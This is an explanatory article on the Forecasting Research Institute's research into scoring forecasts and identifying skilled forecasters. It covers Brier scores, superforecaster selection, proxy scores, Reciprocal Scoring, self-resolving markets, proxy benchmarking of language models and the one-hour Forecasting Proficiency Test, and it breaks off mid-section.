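# The Forecasting Research Institute's research on identifying skilled forecasters and measuring accuracy

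## Before 2021: measuring skill by track record, and where that fails

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people forecast future events and how to tell which of them do it well. The forecasts are mostly probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a ceasefire holds until June or a 2% chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity this century. Anyone can check the ceasefire forecast within months, but much of FRI's work concerns forecasts like the pandemic one, including many about artificial intelligence, where the outcome may be decades away or may never be known.

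Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, founded FRI with Josh Rosenberg and others. Tegan McCaslin (2022) introduced it to the public that December in *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)*. Her list of planned projects opened with a "forecasting proficiency test for quickly and cheaply identifying accurate forecasters" and included ways of judging answers to far-future and unresolvable questions. Both plans respond to the limits of an older method that Tetlock had helped establish, in which people forecast many events and researchers check their accuracy once the questions resolve, meaning the outcomes are known.

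### Scoring a probability

One outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance may have judged well even if the day stays dry. The usual way to score forecasters is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

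Now suppose that the true probability of the event is p. The expected score is

p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is, and forecasters can't change it. The term (f − p)² is zero when f equals p and grows as f moves away from p in either direction. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. For example, if the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

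A proper rule can still go wrong if the prizes are badly designed. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, draws on the football prediction contests of his mathematics department at York to make this point. When only the winner gets anything, the people lying second or third near the end do better to drop their real beliefs and gamble on bold forecasts. (Papers on the tournaments below add the squared errors for "happens" and "doesn't happen", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible.)

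### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), over 25,000 people had signed up and together submitted more than a million forecasts by the time the tournament ended in 2015.

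Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the project's first two years. Year 1 began with 2,246 participants. They forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and 85 of them counted towards the first year's scores. The project then put the five best performers from each of 12 experimental conditions into five elite teams. These 60 people were the first superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, summarise the method as starting with thousands of forecasters, asking 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%.

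The recipe needs that many questions because luck affects the score on any one question far more than skill does. MacKay's arithmetic is simplest for events with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always scores 0.25. A rival who is always ten points off says 60%, and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. The error adds 0.01 to the rival's average score, while luck moves the score on each question by 0.1 either way. Over N questions, the typical swing in the average shrinks to 0.1/√N. After 100 questions, that swing equals the 0.01 gap in skill, and the worse forecaster still finishes ahead about 16% of the time. It takes 400 questions to bring that down to about 2%.

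A simulation in Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* supports the same conclusion. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference between a perfect forecaster and a noisy one reached statistical significance less than half the time. Both calculations assume independent questions, which makes differences in skill look easier to detect than they are when questions are related. Five questions about the same war, for example, provide less evidence than five independent ones.

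Among two thousand contestants, some will top the table by luck. If the 60 winners had succeeded by luck alone, their scores would have moved back towards the average in Year 2, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. In the first week a question was open, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 on the doubled scale, against 0.40 for trained forecasters in ordinary teams. In the last week, the averages were 0.07 and 0.16.

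Selection doesn't fully explain those gaps, because the superforecasters worked with one another in Year 2. The project's researchers concluded in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The whole pool gives cleaner evidence of lasting skill, because most of its forecasters never joined an elite team. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year.

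### Before there is a record

A track record takes most of a year to build. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied how to judge forecasters' skill before then, using IARPA's follow-up tournament of 2018 and 2019. In the first season, 326 active volunteers forecast on a pool of 188 questions. They had first spent about 50 minutes on tests of numeracy, pattern-finding, cognitive reflection (sums with a tempting wrong answer), open-mindedness and political knowledge. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) had linked much the same traits to accuracy among 743 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

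The tests helped modestly. Together with age, gender and education, they explained about 14% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. After only 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did, and after 80 the best model explained 57% of the variation. Part of that early signal was diligence, since until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made was more informative than the accuracy of those forecasts. In the second season, which used paid online workers and a set of tests a third as long, past performance again overtook the tests after 20 questions. Education strongly predicted accuracy among the volunteers but did not help predict it among the paid workers, only 11% of whom had a degree.

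The result also depended on how the researchers computed past accuracy. The 57% came from an item response model, a technique from exam design that estimates each person's ability together with each question's difficulty and informativeness. The model also adjusted for forecasting getting easier as the closing date approaches. Simply averaging each person's standardised accuracy gave 34%.

Atanasov and Himmelstein's review sorts the known signs of skill into five families, roughly from strongest to weakest: accuracy on resolved questions, closeness to other people's forecasts (intersubjective measures), behaviour such as frequent updating, dispositions such as fluid intelligence, and subject expertise. Only accuracy can't be measured until questions resolve, which is why intersubjective measures such as proxy scores and Reciprocal Scoring are attractive, as is a short proficiency test.

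### What a good record is a record of

Forecasters in these tournaments chose which questions to answer and when. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, asked whether good and bad forecasters make these choices differently. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), by Hauenstein and colleagues, reanalysed the Good Judgment Project's first two years with a model that separates underlying ability from strategic responding, meaning the choice of which questions to answer and when. Strategic responding distinguished superforecasters from everyone else, so it is hard to tell how much of their better scores came from ability and how much from these choices. When the model included such factors, the benefits that the project had claimed for training and teamwork shrank or vanished, and in some cases reversed.

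Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that accurate forecasters must have. She proposes a joint experiment in which everybody answers the same questions in the same period. Her reply is a fair defence of the tournament as a contest, and voluntary forecasting platforms do benefit from people who know when not to forecast. It helps less with the questions that FRI took up. Someone who wants a probability for an event in 2050 needs a forecast on that question now, so the part of a forecaster's record that came from skipping questions and waiting is of little use.

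It is unclear how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from forecasting late. The project compared people with others on the same question, so they gained nothing by picking easy questions but could still gain by waiting. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) tested scoring rules that account for timing on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Superforecasters scored better under the time-weighted rule the researchers preferred than under the others, so late forecasting probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the researchers also used that result as a reason to prefer the rule, which weakens it as evidence.

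### From many forecasts to one

Decision-makers usually want a single forecast that combines many people's forecasts, and measures of skill matter largely because they can improve it. If three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean and median are both 0.70. Another method converts each forecast f to log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1, then averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. In this example, the log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and their average is 0.88, which converts back to about 0.71.

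Even the plain mean of the forecasts is guaranteed a better Brier score than the average of the individual scores, by exactly the variance of the forecasts. If the event occurs, the three people score 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which averages 0.097, while the mean forecast scores 0.09. MacKay traces this advantage to the curvature of the scoring rule. The best member of the crowd can still score better than the mean forecast, as the person who forecast 0.8 did here.

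Extremizing pushes the aggregate further from 50%. Multiplying the average log-odds of 0.88 by 1.5 gives 1.32, or a probability of about 0.79, almost as high as the most confident of the three forecasts. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds an independent clue that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, the same as having one clue. But if both forecasters found the same clue, 70% is correct and extremizing makes the crowd overconfident. The right multiplier therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the practical way to find it is to check past aggregates against outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein used 1.5 on Good Judgment Project data and noted that they had not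 tuned it for accuracy.

An aggregate can also give more weight to better forecasters. If the person at 0.8 has the strongest record and counts double, the weighted mean rises to 0.725. At the extreme, the organiser uses only the best forecasters, as with a panel of superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein's formula used the most recent 72% of forecasts and gave more weight to people who updated often. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that weighting by almost any valid estimate of skill beat equal weights, while more elaborate estimates added little. Individual accuracy is an imperfect basis for weighting, though. If 19 forecasters make the same forecast for the same reasons, a twentieth with different information may improve the crowd's forecast more than any of them, even if she is no more accurate.

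### Slow, unobservable and rare outcomes

All of these methods, from picking superforecasters to tuning an aggregate, depend on questions whose outcomes are known. McCaslin named long-run outcomes, unobservable outcomes and low-probability events as gaps in the science that kept forecasting from some of its most important uses.

The most obvious problem with track records is the wait for questions to resolve. FRI's first big dataset came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters considered threats to humanity over the next century. A good record on questions that closed after 102 days might carry over to such horizons, but there is very little data to test this. Some of the reasons, according to the blogger niplav, are that older long-range forecasts rarely came with probabilities and many were too vague to score.

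Questions about policy have a different problem. Whether a treaty would lower the risk of nuclear war depends on what would happen with the treaty and without it, and only one of those can happen. A tournament can ask for the probability of war in each case, score the forecast whose condition comes true, and cancel the other. But the treaty's effect is the difference between the two probabilities, which nobody can observe however long they wait.

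Even when a question about a rare event resolves on time, the outcome may provide almost no information about forecasting skill. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% raises the expected squared error by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The ten-point error on a coin toss raised it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. A tenfold error in either direction on the probability of a catastrophe therefore has no noticeable effect on a forecaster's average score in any ordinary tournament. Differences of that size are easy to produce by accident. For example, extremizing a crowd's 1% forecast with the same multiplier of 1.5 turns it into 0.1%.

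The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives more weight to mistakes about rare events. It penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, which is much harsher near 0 and 1. Under this rule, the mistake about the rare event adds about 0.007 to the penalty on average, and the mistake about the coin toss still adds about three times as much, 0.020. But changing the scoring rule doesn't make rare events more frequent. At a true probability of 0.1%, a tournament would need 1,000 independent questions to expect one to come true.

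## 2021 to 2023: scoring forecasters against each other

### Using the crowd in place of the outcome

An organiser can compute a proxy score as soon as the forecasts are in, without knowing the outcome. The score replaces the outcome in the Brier formula with c, the aggregate of many people's forecasts, so a forecast of f scores (f − c)². Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, credits the idea to a 2017 paper by Witkowski and colleagues, who mainly had ordinary forecasting questions in mind.

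The method relies on crowds usually being closer to the truth than their members. If the true probability is p, the proxy score splits into three terms:

(f − c)² = (f − p)² − 2(f − p)(c − p) + (c − p)².

The term (f − p)² measures skill and also appears in the expected Brier score. The term (c − p)² is the same for everyone who answers the question. The remaining term, the product in the middle, averages zero over many questions if the crowd is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero and are unrelated to the forecaster's own. The proxy score then ranks forecasters in the same order as (f − p)² would.

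Under those conditions, scoring forecasters against the crowd can work better than scoring them against outcomes. An outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is 50 points away from a true probability of 50%, while a decent crowd might typically be ten points off. With outcomes, it takes about 400 resolved questions to separate a perfect forecaster who always says 50% from a rival who says 60%. With such a crowd, it takes only 16, because luck moves the gap between their scores by 0.02 per question instead of 0.1. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* supports this argument with a simulation and a study of 894 people, in which comparisons with peers captured forecasting ability more efficiently than outcomes did.

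When the crowd is biased, proxy scores can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and the crowd says 0.05. A forecaster who also says 0.05 gets a perfect proxy score of 0, although her expected Brier score is (0.05 − 0.30)² + 0.21 = 0.2725. A forecaster who says 0.30 gets a worse proxy score, 0.0625, although her expected Brier score of 0.21 is the best possible. If the crowd underestimates the probability on every question of this kind, adding questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

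### An experiment before the 2020 election

*The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) tested how well similarity to peers identifies good forecasters. The same researchers had presented the design and main numbers two years earlier in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. In the months before the 2020 US election, 406 online workers forecast 12 events, such as the winner of the presidency and the closing level of the Dow Jones index on 4 November. The study had five rounds, about three weeks apart, and 175 people took part in all of them. Everyone in a round answered the same questions, so nobody could gain by choosing which questions to answer or by waiting to answer them.

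The researchers mostly used a variant called the expected Brier score, which averages the Brier scores a forecast would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance and the crowd gives it 25%, her expected score is 0.25 × 0.85² + 0.75 × 0.15² = 0.1975. This equals the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.01, plus 0.1875. The second number is the same for everyone answering that question, so the expected score ranks them in the same order as the squared distance does.

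Forecasters' average proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with their average Brier scores. Both averages came from the same forecasts, which could inflate the correlation, so the researchers also split 11 of the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on one group predicted Brier scores on the other almost as well as Brier scores on the first group did.

The proxy worked better for identifying poor forecasters than for separating good ones from excellent ones. In each round, the person with the best proxy record so far was about as accurate as the average of a much larger crowd. This was the same person every time, so the result might have been luck, and the researchers also drew people at random from the top 50. These people did better than random members of the full sample because they made fewer large errors. Groups of top-ranked forecasters had no clear advantage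 over larger random crowds, whose averages cancel most large errors. Proxy scores therefore made it possible to match the crowd's accuracy with fewer people, but not to exceed it, at least on a dozen events from one autumn.

These participants were competing for accuracy prizes, and forecasters may behave differently if they know their pay depends on agreeing with others. Lehmann's example is a game that pays two players for giving an image the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Proxy scores give forecasters a similar reason to ignore information that others don't have, and Witkowski and colleagues acknowledged that their rule doesn't fully guarantee honesty. The problem may be small in practice, since Lehmann reviews an experiment on low-probability events in which proxy scoring improved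 accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

### Reciprocal Scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, describes a method that rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a more carefully chosen crowd. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who also works with FRI. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Each person gets a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and that median. Nobody needs to learn the outcome, so a question can concern the year 2100 or a policy that no government ever adopts.

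When forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the other group's median, a forecaster maximizes her expected prize by reporting what she expects that median to be. This equals her own belief about the event only if she expects the other group to be right on average.

A forecaster might instead expect the others to be lazy. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a large prize if all three answers match. Everyone answering 500 million is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, but so is everyone answering 0 or everyone answering 100 million. If Anna and Charlie answer 0, Bob loses the prize by doing the modelling and reporting what he finds.

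Four assumptions remove the low-effort equilibria: Anna always works hard, Bob and Charlie know that the group contains someone like her, the prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone believes that people who work seriously will reach the same answer. Bob can then win only by matching Anna's answer, which requires doing the work himself. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because careful people often disagree on the answers to questions that need such a method.

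Even if all four assumptions hold, forecasters only reach the answer that hard work produces, which may be wrong. The paper also has a more formal model, in which each forecaster pays for a noisy signal centred on the truth and a bigger prize leads forecasters to buy more precise signals. Centring the signals on the truth rules out shared bias by assumption. If every signal were centred on half the true number, forecasters would converge on that wrong number instead.

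### Study 1: does the incentive work?

In June 2021, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept 1,284 after exclusions. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Central Park. For each quantity, they gave five percentiles, ranging from the 5th (a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th.

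The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group knew that $100 prizes would go to the five people with the best Brier scores. Another knew that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group knew that five winners would be drawn at random. The table shows each group's median error, standardised so that the control group's mean is 0. Lower scores are better.

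| Condition | People | Middle estimate only | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal Scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the primary measure, which used only the middle estimate, the Brier and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both were more accurate than the control group. They also spent similar time on the survey, with medians of 41 and 44 minutes against 37 for the control group. The results are good evidence that Reciprocal Scoring produces more accurate forecasts than offering no accuracy incentive, but weaker evidence that it works as well as the Brier score. Mean scores, which are more sensitive to very bad forecasts, were 0.12 better than the control group's under Reciprocal Scoring and 0.18 better under Brier scoring.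 With a standard error of 0.05 in each group, the data are also consistent with forecasts being moderately less accurate under Reciprocal Scoring than under Brier scoring.

The Brier group did better on the secondary measure (p = 0.03), but that measure isn't a proper scoring rule. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and all five percentiles, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering the same number five times, and forecasters who honestly report a wide range tend to score worse. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may account for some of its lead.

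Lehmann's more basic objection is that the experiment didn't have two groups predicting each other. Participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes, so Lehmann considers the set-up closer to proxy scoring. The superforecasters had their own reason to work hard, so the low-effort equilibria couldn't arise in the same way. Participants may also have treated a question about what superforecasters would say as a question about what would happen. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the reciprocal group's median forecast was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000.

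### Study 2: thirteen COVID-19 policies

In the second study, two groups predicted each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies. The estimated effect of each policy was the difference between the two forecasts.

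Forecasters had to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that everything else stayed equal. With an ordinary conditional question, someone who believed that mask mandates save lives might still forecast more deaths given a mandate, because governments might impose one when many people are dying.

The teams' estimates of lives saved in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Together, the teams estimated that a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies. The researchers note that the real orders were often looser than the one in their question.

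Lehmann treats this study as a demonstration of how to use the method, because nobody can observe the policies' true effects. The agreement between teams is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The teams didn't communicate, but they drew on the same kinds of public material, such as published epidemiological models and news reports, so an error in those sources could have misled both.

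The baseline forecasts did resolve, and they show that a good panel can be far off. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 were reported. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by late September. The policy ranking may still be right, but the estimated effects could be too small, because a baseline that is too low leaves fewer deaths for any policy to prevent.

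### Bias, private information and laziness

Karger and colleagues recognized that a forecaster might expect the other group to be biased and adjust her answer to match. They reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on a broad range of questions, so betting on their bias is a poor strategy. This is reasonable for the kinds of questions on which the panel earned its record, but applying it to other questions assumes that the panel is well calibrated on those too. A forecaster who foresaw the 2021 death toll would also have expected to lose money by reporting it unless she thought the other team had foreseen it too. In an anonymous survey after Study 2, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was only about 15%.

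Private information creates a similar temptation. Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in a language that few of her rivals read. The paper proposes using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so she should use the article.

That figure depends heavily on the 50 people searching independently. If they search in the same places and amount to only five independent searches, the chance that they all miss the article is 0.9^5, or 59%. With a team of 12, as in Study 2, it is 28% even if everyone searches independently. Anyone who finds the article must also persuade enough of the team to move the median. Reciprocal Scoring therefore works best with information that is public but takes effort to find, and worst with the rare insight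 that might make one forecaster better than the rest.

To discourage laziness, the researchers propose recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions and giving prizes for well-argued explanations. To prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating, they suggest anonymous membership and more than two teams. These measures seem sensible, but Study 1 didn't test them. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment with a simpler peer-prediction game in which online workers played repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. People paid a flat fee were more truthful, which shows that paying for agreement can make reports less honest. But the game made collusion unusually easy and honesty effortless, so it is a poor guide to how skilled forecasters would behave on hard questions.

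### From resolvable to unresolvable questions

Study 1 mainly tested whether people make an effort when a prize depends on other people's forecasts. That result could plausibly carry over to questions about 2100, because the incentive is the same. The panel's accuracy is much less likely to carry over. Participants forecast less than a month ahead and had a link to historical data for every question, so careful people had good reason to reach similar and roughly correct answers. There is no comparable data on human extinction, so careful people could agree on a wrong answer, and they would have no outcome to check it against.

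Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept part of this objection. They call intersubjective measures a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or predict objective indicators of the truth. They also propose "shadowing", which pairs every long-run question with a reciprocal one. A team forecasting engineered pandemics over the next 25 years would learn within days how well it had predicted another team's forecasts. Predicting those forecasts is useful practice in understanding other forecasters' reasoning, but a team could become very good at it without learning anything about pandemics.

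### Asking for two forecasts, and markets that resolve themselves

One way to ease the conflict between honesty and agreement is to ask forecasters both what they believe and what they think others will believe. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho found that predictions of others' beliefs could also be used to measure skill. A forecaster can then report her own belief and compete for the prize with her prediction of what others believe.

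*Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, a 2024 study by Helmer, Zhu and colleagues from FRI and several universities, extended this work by asking participants to make their own forecasts and then predict those of both an average forecaster and a superforecaster. Participants could then revise their original answers, and finally chose the set they considered most accurate. Those who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to forecast well themselves, and there was some evidence that the exercise improved their own forecasts. Anyone who trusts superforecasters and knows what one would say should already have adopted that forecast, so a large gap between a participant's own forecast and their superforecaster prediction needs explaining.

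Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, redesigned the incentive itself. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast r then stands in for the outcome. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the market from the previous forecast q₀ to her own forecast q:

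r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

If a forecaster moves the market from 50% to 60% and it ends at 80%, she earns about 0.10. If it ends at 40%, she loses about 0.06.

Paying people for matching a peer usually gives them a reason to distort their forecasts. If the peer sees a forecaster's report, she can try to mislead him. If he doesn't see it, she does better to hedge towards what everyone believed at the start. In this design, the last forecaster has seen at least k later reports that she couldn't see. If those reports contain enough independent information, she has too little influence on the final forecast to gain from distorting hers, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. The design also discourages laziness better than the Anna, Bob and Charlie game, because if everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and the payment for improvement is zero.

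The proof assumes that all forecasters are rational, start from the same prior beliefs and receive information that is independent given the outcome. The independence assumption rules out a shared misleading source, so the market doesn't solve the problem of a biased crowd. Srinivasan and colleagues left experimental tests to future work. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers the design for a different purpose, also raises concerns about the assumption that everyone takes part exactly once, and predicts that such a market would be hard to run without controlling who joins.

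### Proxy scores for language models

Developers of language models want quick scores because old questions may appear in a model's training data and new ones take weeks or months to resolve. In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) scored each model against an aggregate of other models' forecasts. The proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores on existing data. They predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores did and were much less noisy over time.

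The choice of aggregate made a large difference. Simple means and medians could perform poorly, while averaging the log-odds and then extremizing the result gave consistently strong correlations. Simple averages probably do worse because they often stay too close to 50%, which penalises models that are confident and right. If an event has a true probability of 90% and the mean forecast is 70%, a model that forecasts 70% gets a perfect proxy score and beats one that forecasts 90%. Extremizing moves the aggregate towards the better forecast, but if the models share a mistake, it moves the aggregate the wrong way. For example, if every model forecasts 5% for an event with a true probability of 30%, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 lowers the aggregate to about 1.2%.

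## 2024 and 2025: a one-hour test of forecasting ability

Proxy scores don't require waiting for outcomes, but they do require a crowd answering the same questions, which an organiser assessing a single applicant doesn't have. FRI developed the Forecasting Proficiency Test (FPT), which takes about an hour, for such cases. Mark Himmelstein, Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues described it in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which first appeared in November 2024 and was revised in 2025.

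### What a test-taker does

The test combines short cognitive tasks with forecasts of real quantities. The following three items illustrate the cognitive tasks, though the numbers are invented.

- **Denominator neglect.** One tray holds 10 beans, of which 1 wins a prize. Another holds 100 beans, of which 8 win. Which tray gives the better chance? The first does, at 10% against 8%, but the eight winning beans tempt people towards the second.
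- **Bayesian updating.** One bag of chips is 60% red and 40% blue, and a second bag is 40% red and 60% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws five chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Four are red and one is blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag? Each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each blue chip divides them by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.
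- **Number series.** What comes next in 4, 7, 13, 25? The gaps double each time, so the answer is 49.

The researchers tested a much longer battery, which also covered vocabulary, graph reading and visual puzzles. It included the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which checks whether people follow the rules of probability, for example by giving an event and its opposite chances that add up to 100%. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) found that this scale predicted accuracy better than any other trait or demographic measure used in three tournaments. The FPT's developers also found that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy, even after controlling for general intelligence.

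The forecasting questions concern quantities with a published history, such as prices and exchange rates. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample question on the closing value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. Test-takers enter their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, which the researchers call quantiles.

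### How the S-score marks five quantiles

The S-score gives each quantile a penalty proportional to its distance from the outcome, but the rate depends on which side the outcome falls. In its basic form, the penalty for an estimate q of the quantile at level α, when the outcome is x, is

α(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − α)(q − x) if x is below q.

Suppose someone answers the rouble question with 80, 86, 90, 94 and 102, and the dollar closes at 92 roubles. The five penalties are 0.6, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 4.1. A more confident forecaster who enters 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92 gets a lower total penalty of 2.7. But if the dollar closes at 110, the first forecaster's penalty is 37.1 and the confident one's is 47.7. Both gave 90 as their middle estimate, so the difference comes from how uncertain they said they were.

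The uneven rates make the score proper. Raising the 95% quantile by one rouble adds 0.05 to the penalty if the outcome falls below it and reduces the penalty by 0.95 if the outcome falls above it. The expected effects cancel out when the chance of a higher outcome is 5%, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering her real 95% quantile. The secondary measure in the Reciprocal Scoring experiment lacked this balance.

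Tournaments more often ask for the probability of each of several ranges, such as "less than 80" and "80 to 85". Zhu and colleagues compared this format with quantiles using data from 1,147 people who completed five forecasting surveys. With quantiles, accuracy in the first survey correlated at 0.58 with accuracy in the last, compared with 0.26 for ranges. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variance in first- and last-survey accuracy with quantiles and only 17% with ranges. Their simulations suggest that ranges measure skill less reliably because they sometimes reward bad judgment. When a quantity ends up in a surprising range, only a poor forecaster who put all their probability on that range can get a perfect score.

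Quantiles also confused more people. Some participants entered their five numbers in descending order, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve. These mistakes lead to very poor scores, and they are fairly stable, because someone who misreads the format one week may well misread it again a month later. Part of the quantile format's reliability could therefore come from consistently identifying people who misunderstood the question. That is useful for screening the general public, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between professional analysts.

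### Comparing people who take the test at different times

An error of five roubles in an exchange rate can't be directly compared with an error of 15 cents in the price of a gallon of petrol. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, therefore divides each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. If those standard deviations are 10 roubles and 30 cents, both errors equal half a standard deviation.

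The FPT's developers can then compare a new test-taker with people who answered earlier versions of the same questions. If an error of half a standard deviation on petrol prices would have beaten 70% of earlier participants, a test-taker with that error gets roughly the same credit in March as in October. An organiser can therefore test one person alone. The weakness is that some months are harder to forecast than others. If a war breaks out and the rouble collapses, everyone who took the test that month will look worse than the earlier participants, whatever their ability. Setti and colleagues found that question difficulty was reasonably stable over about a month, but they expect many factors to change it.

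They also propose replacing the S-score with an item response model that estimates each person's ability from how widely their forecasts scatter around a typical forecast for each question. These estimates are less uncertain than S-scores because the model treats a shared error as a property of the question, but this also makes the measure partly intersubjective. If most people forecast food inflation half a standard deviation too high, the model gives the highest ability estimate to someone who makes the same error and a lower one to someone who forecast the true figure.

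The test takes a candidate an hour, but the full result takes about a month because the forecasts have to resolve. Organisers can mark the cognitive tasks immediately. If they need a result sooner, they have to rely on those tasks or use proxy scores for the forecasts.

### How much of accuracy the test explains

In the main validation study, 1,194 people completed seven weekly surveys, five of which included forecasts. The researchers had announced in advance that they would use forecasts from the middle surveys to predict accuracy in the first and last.

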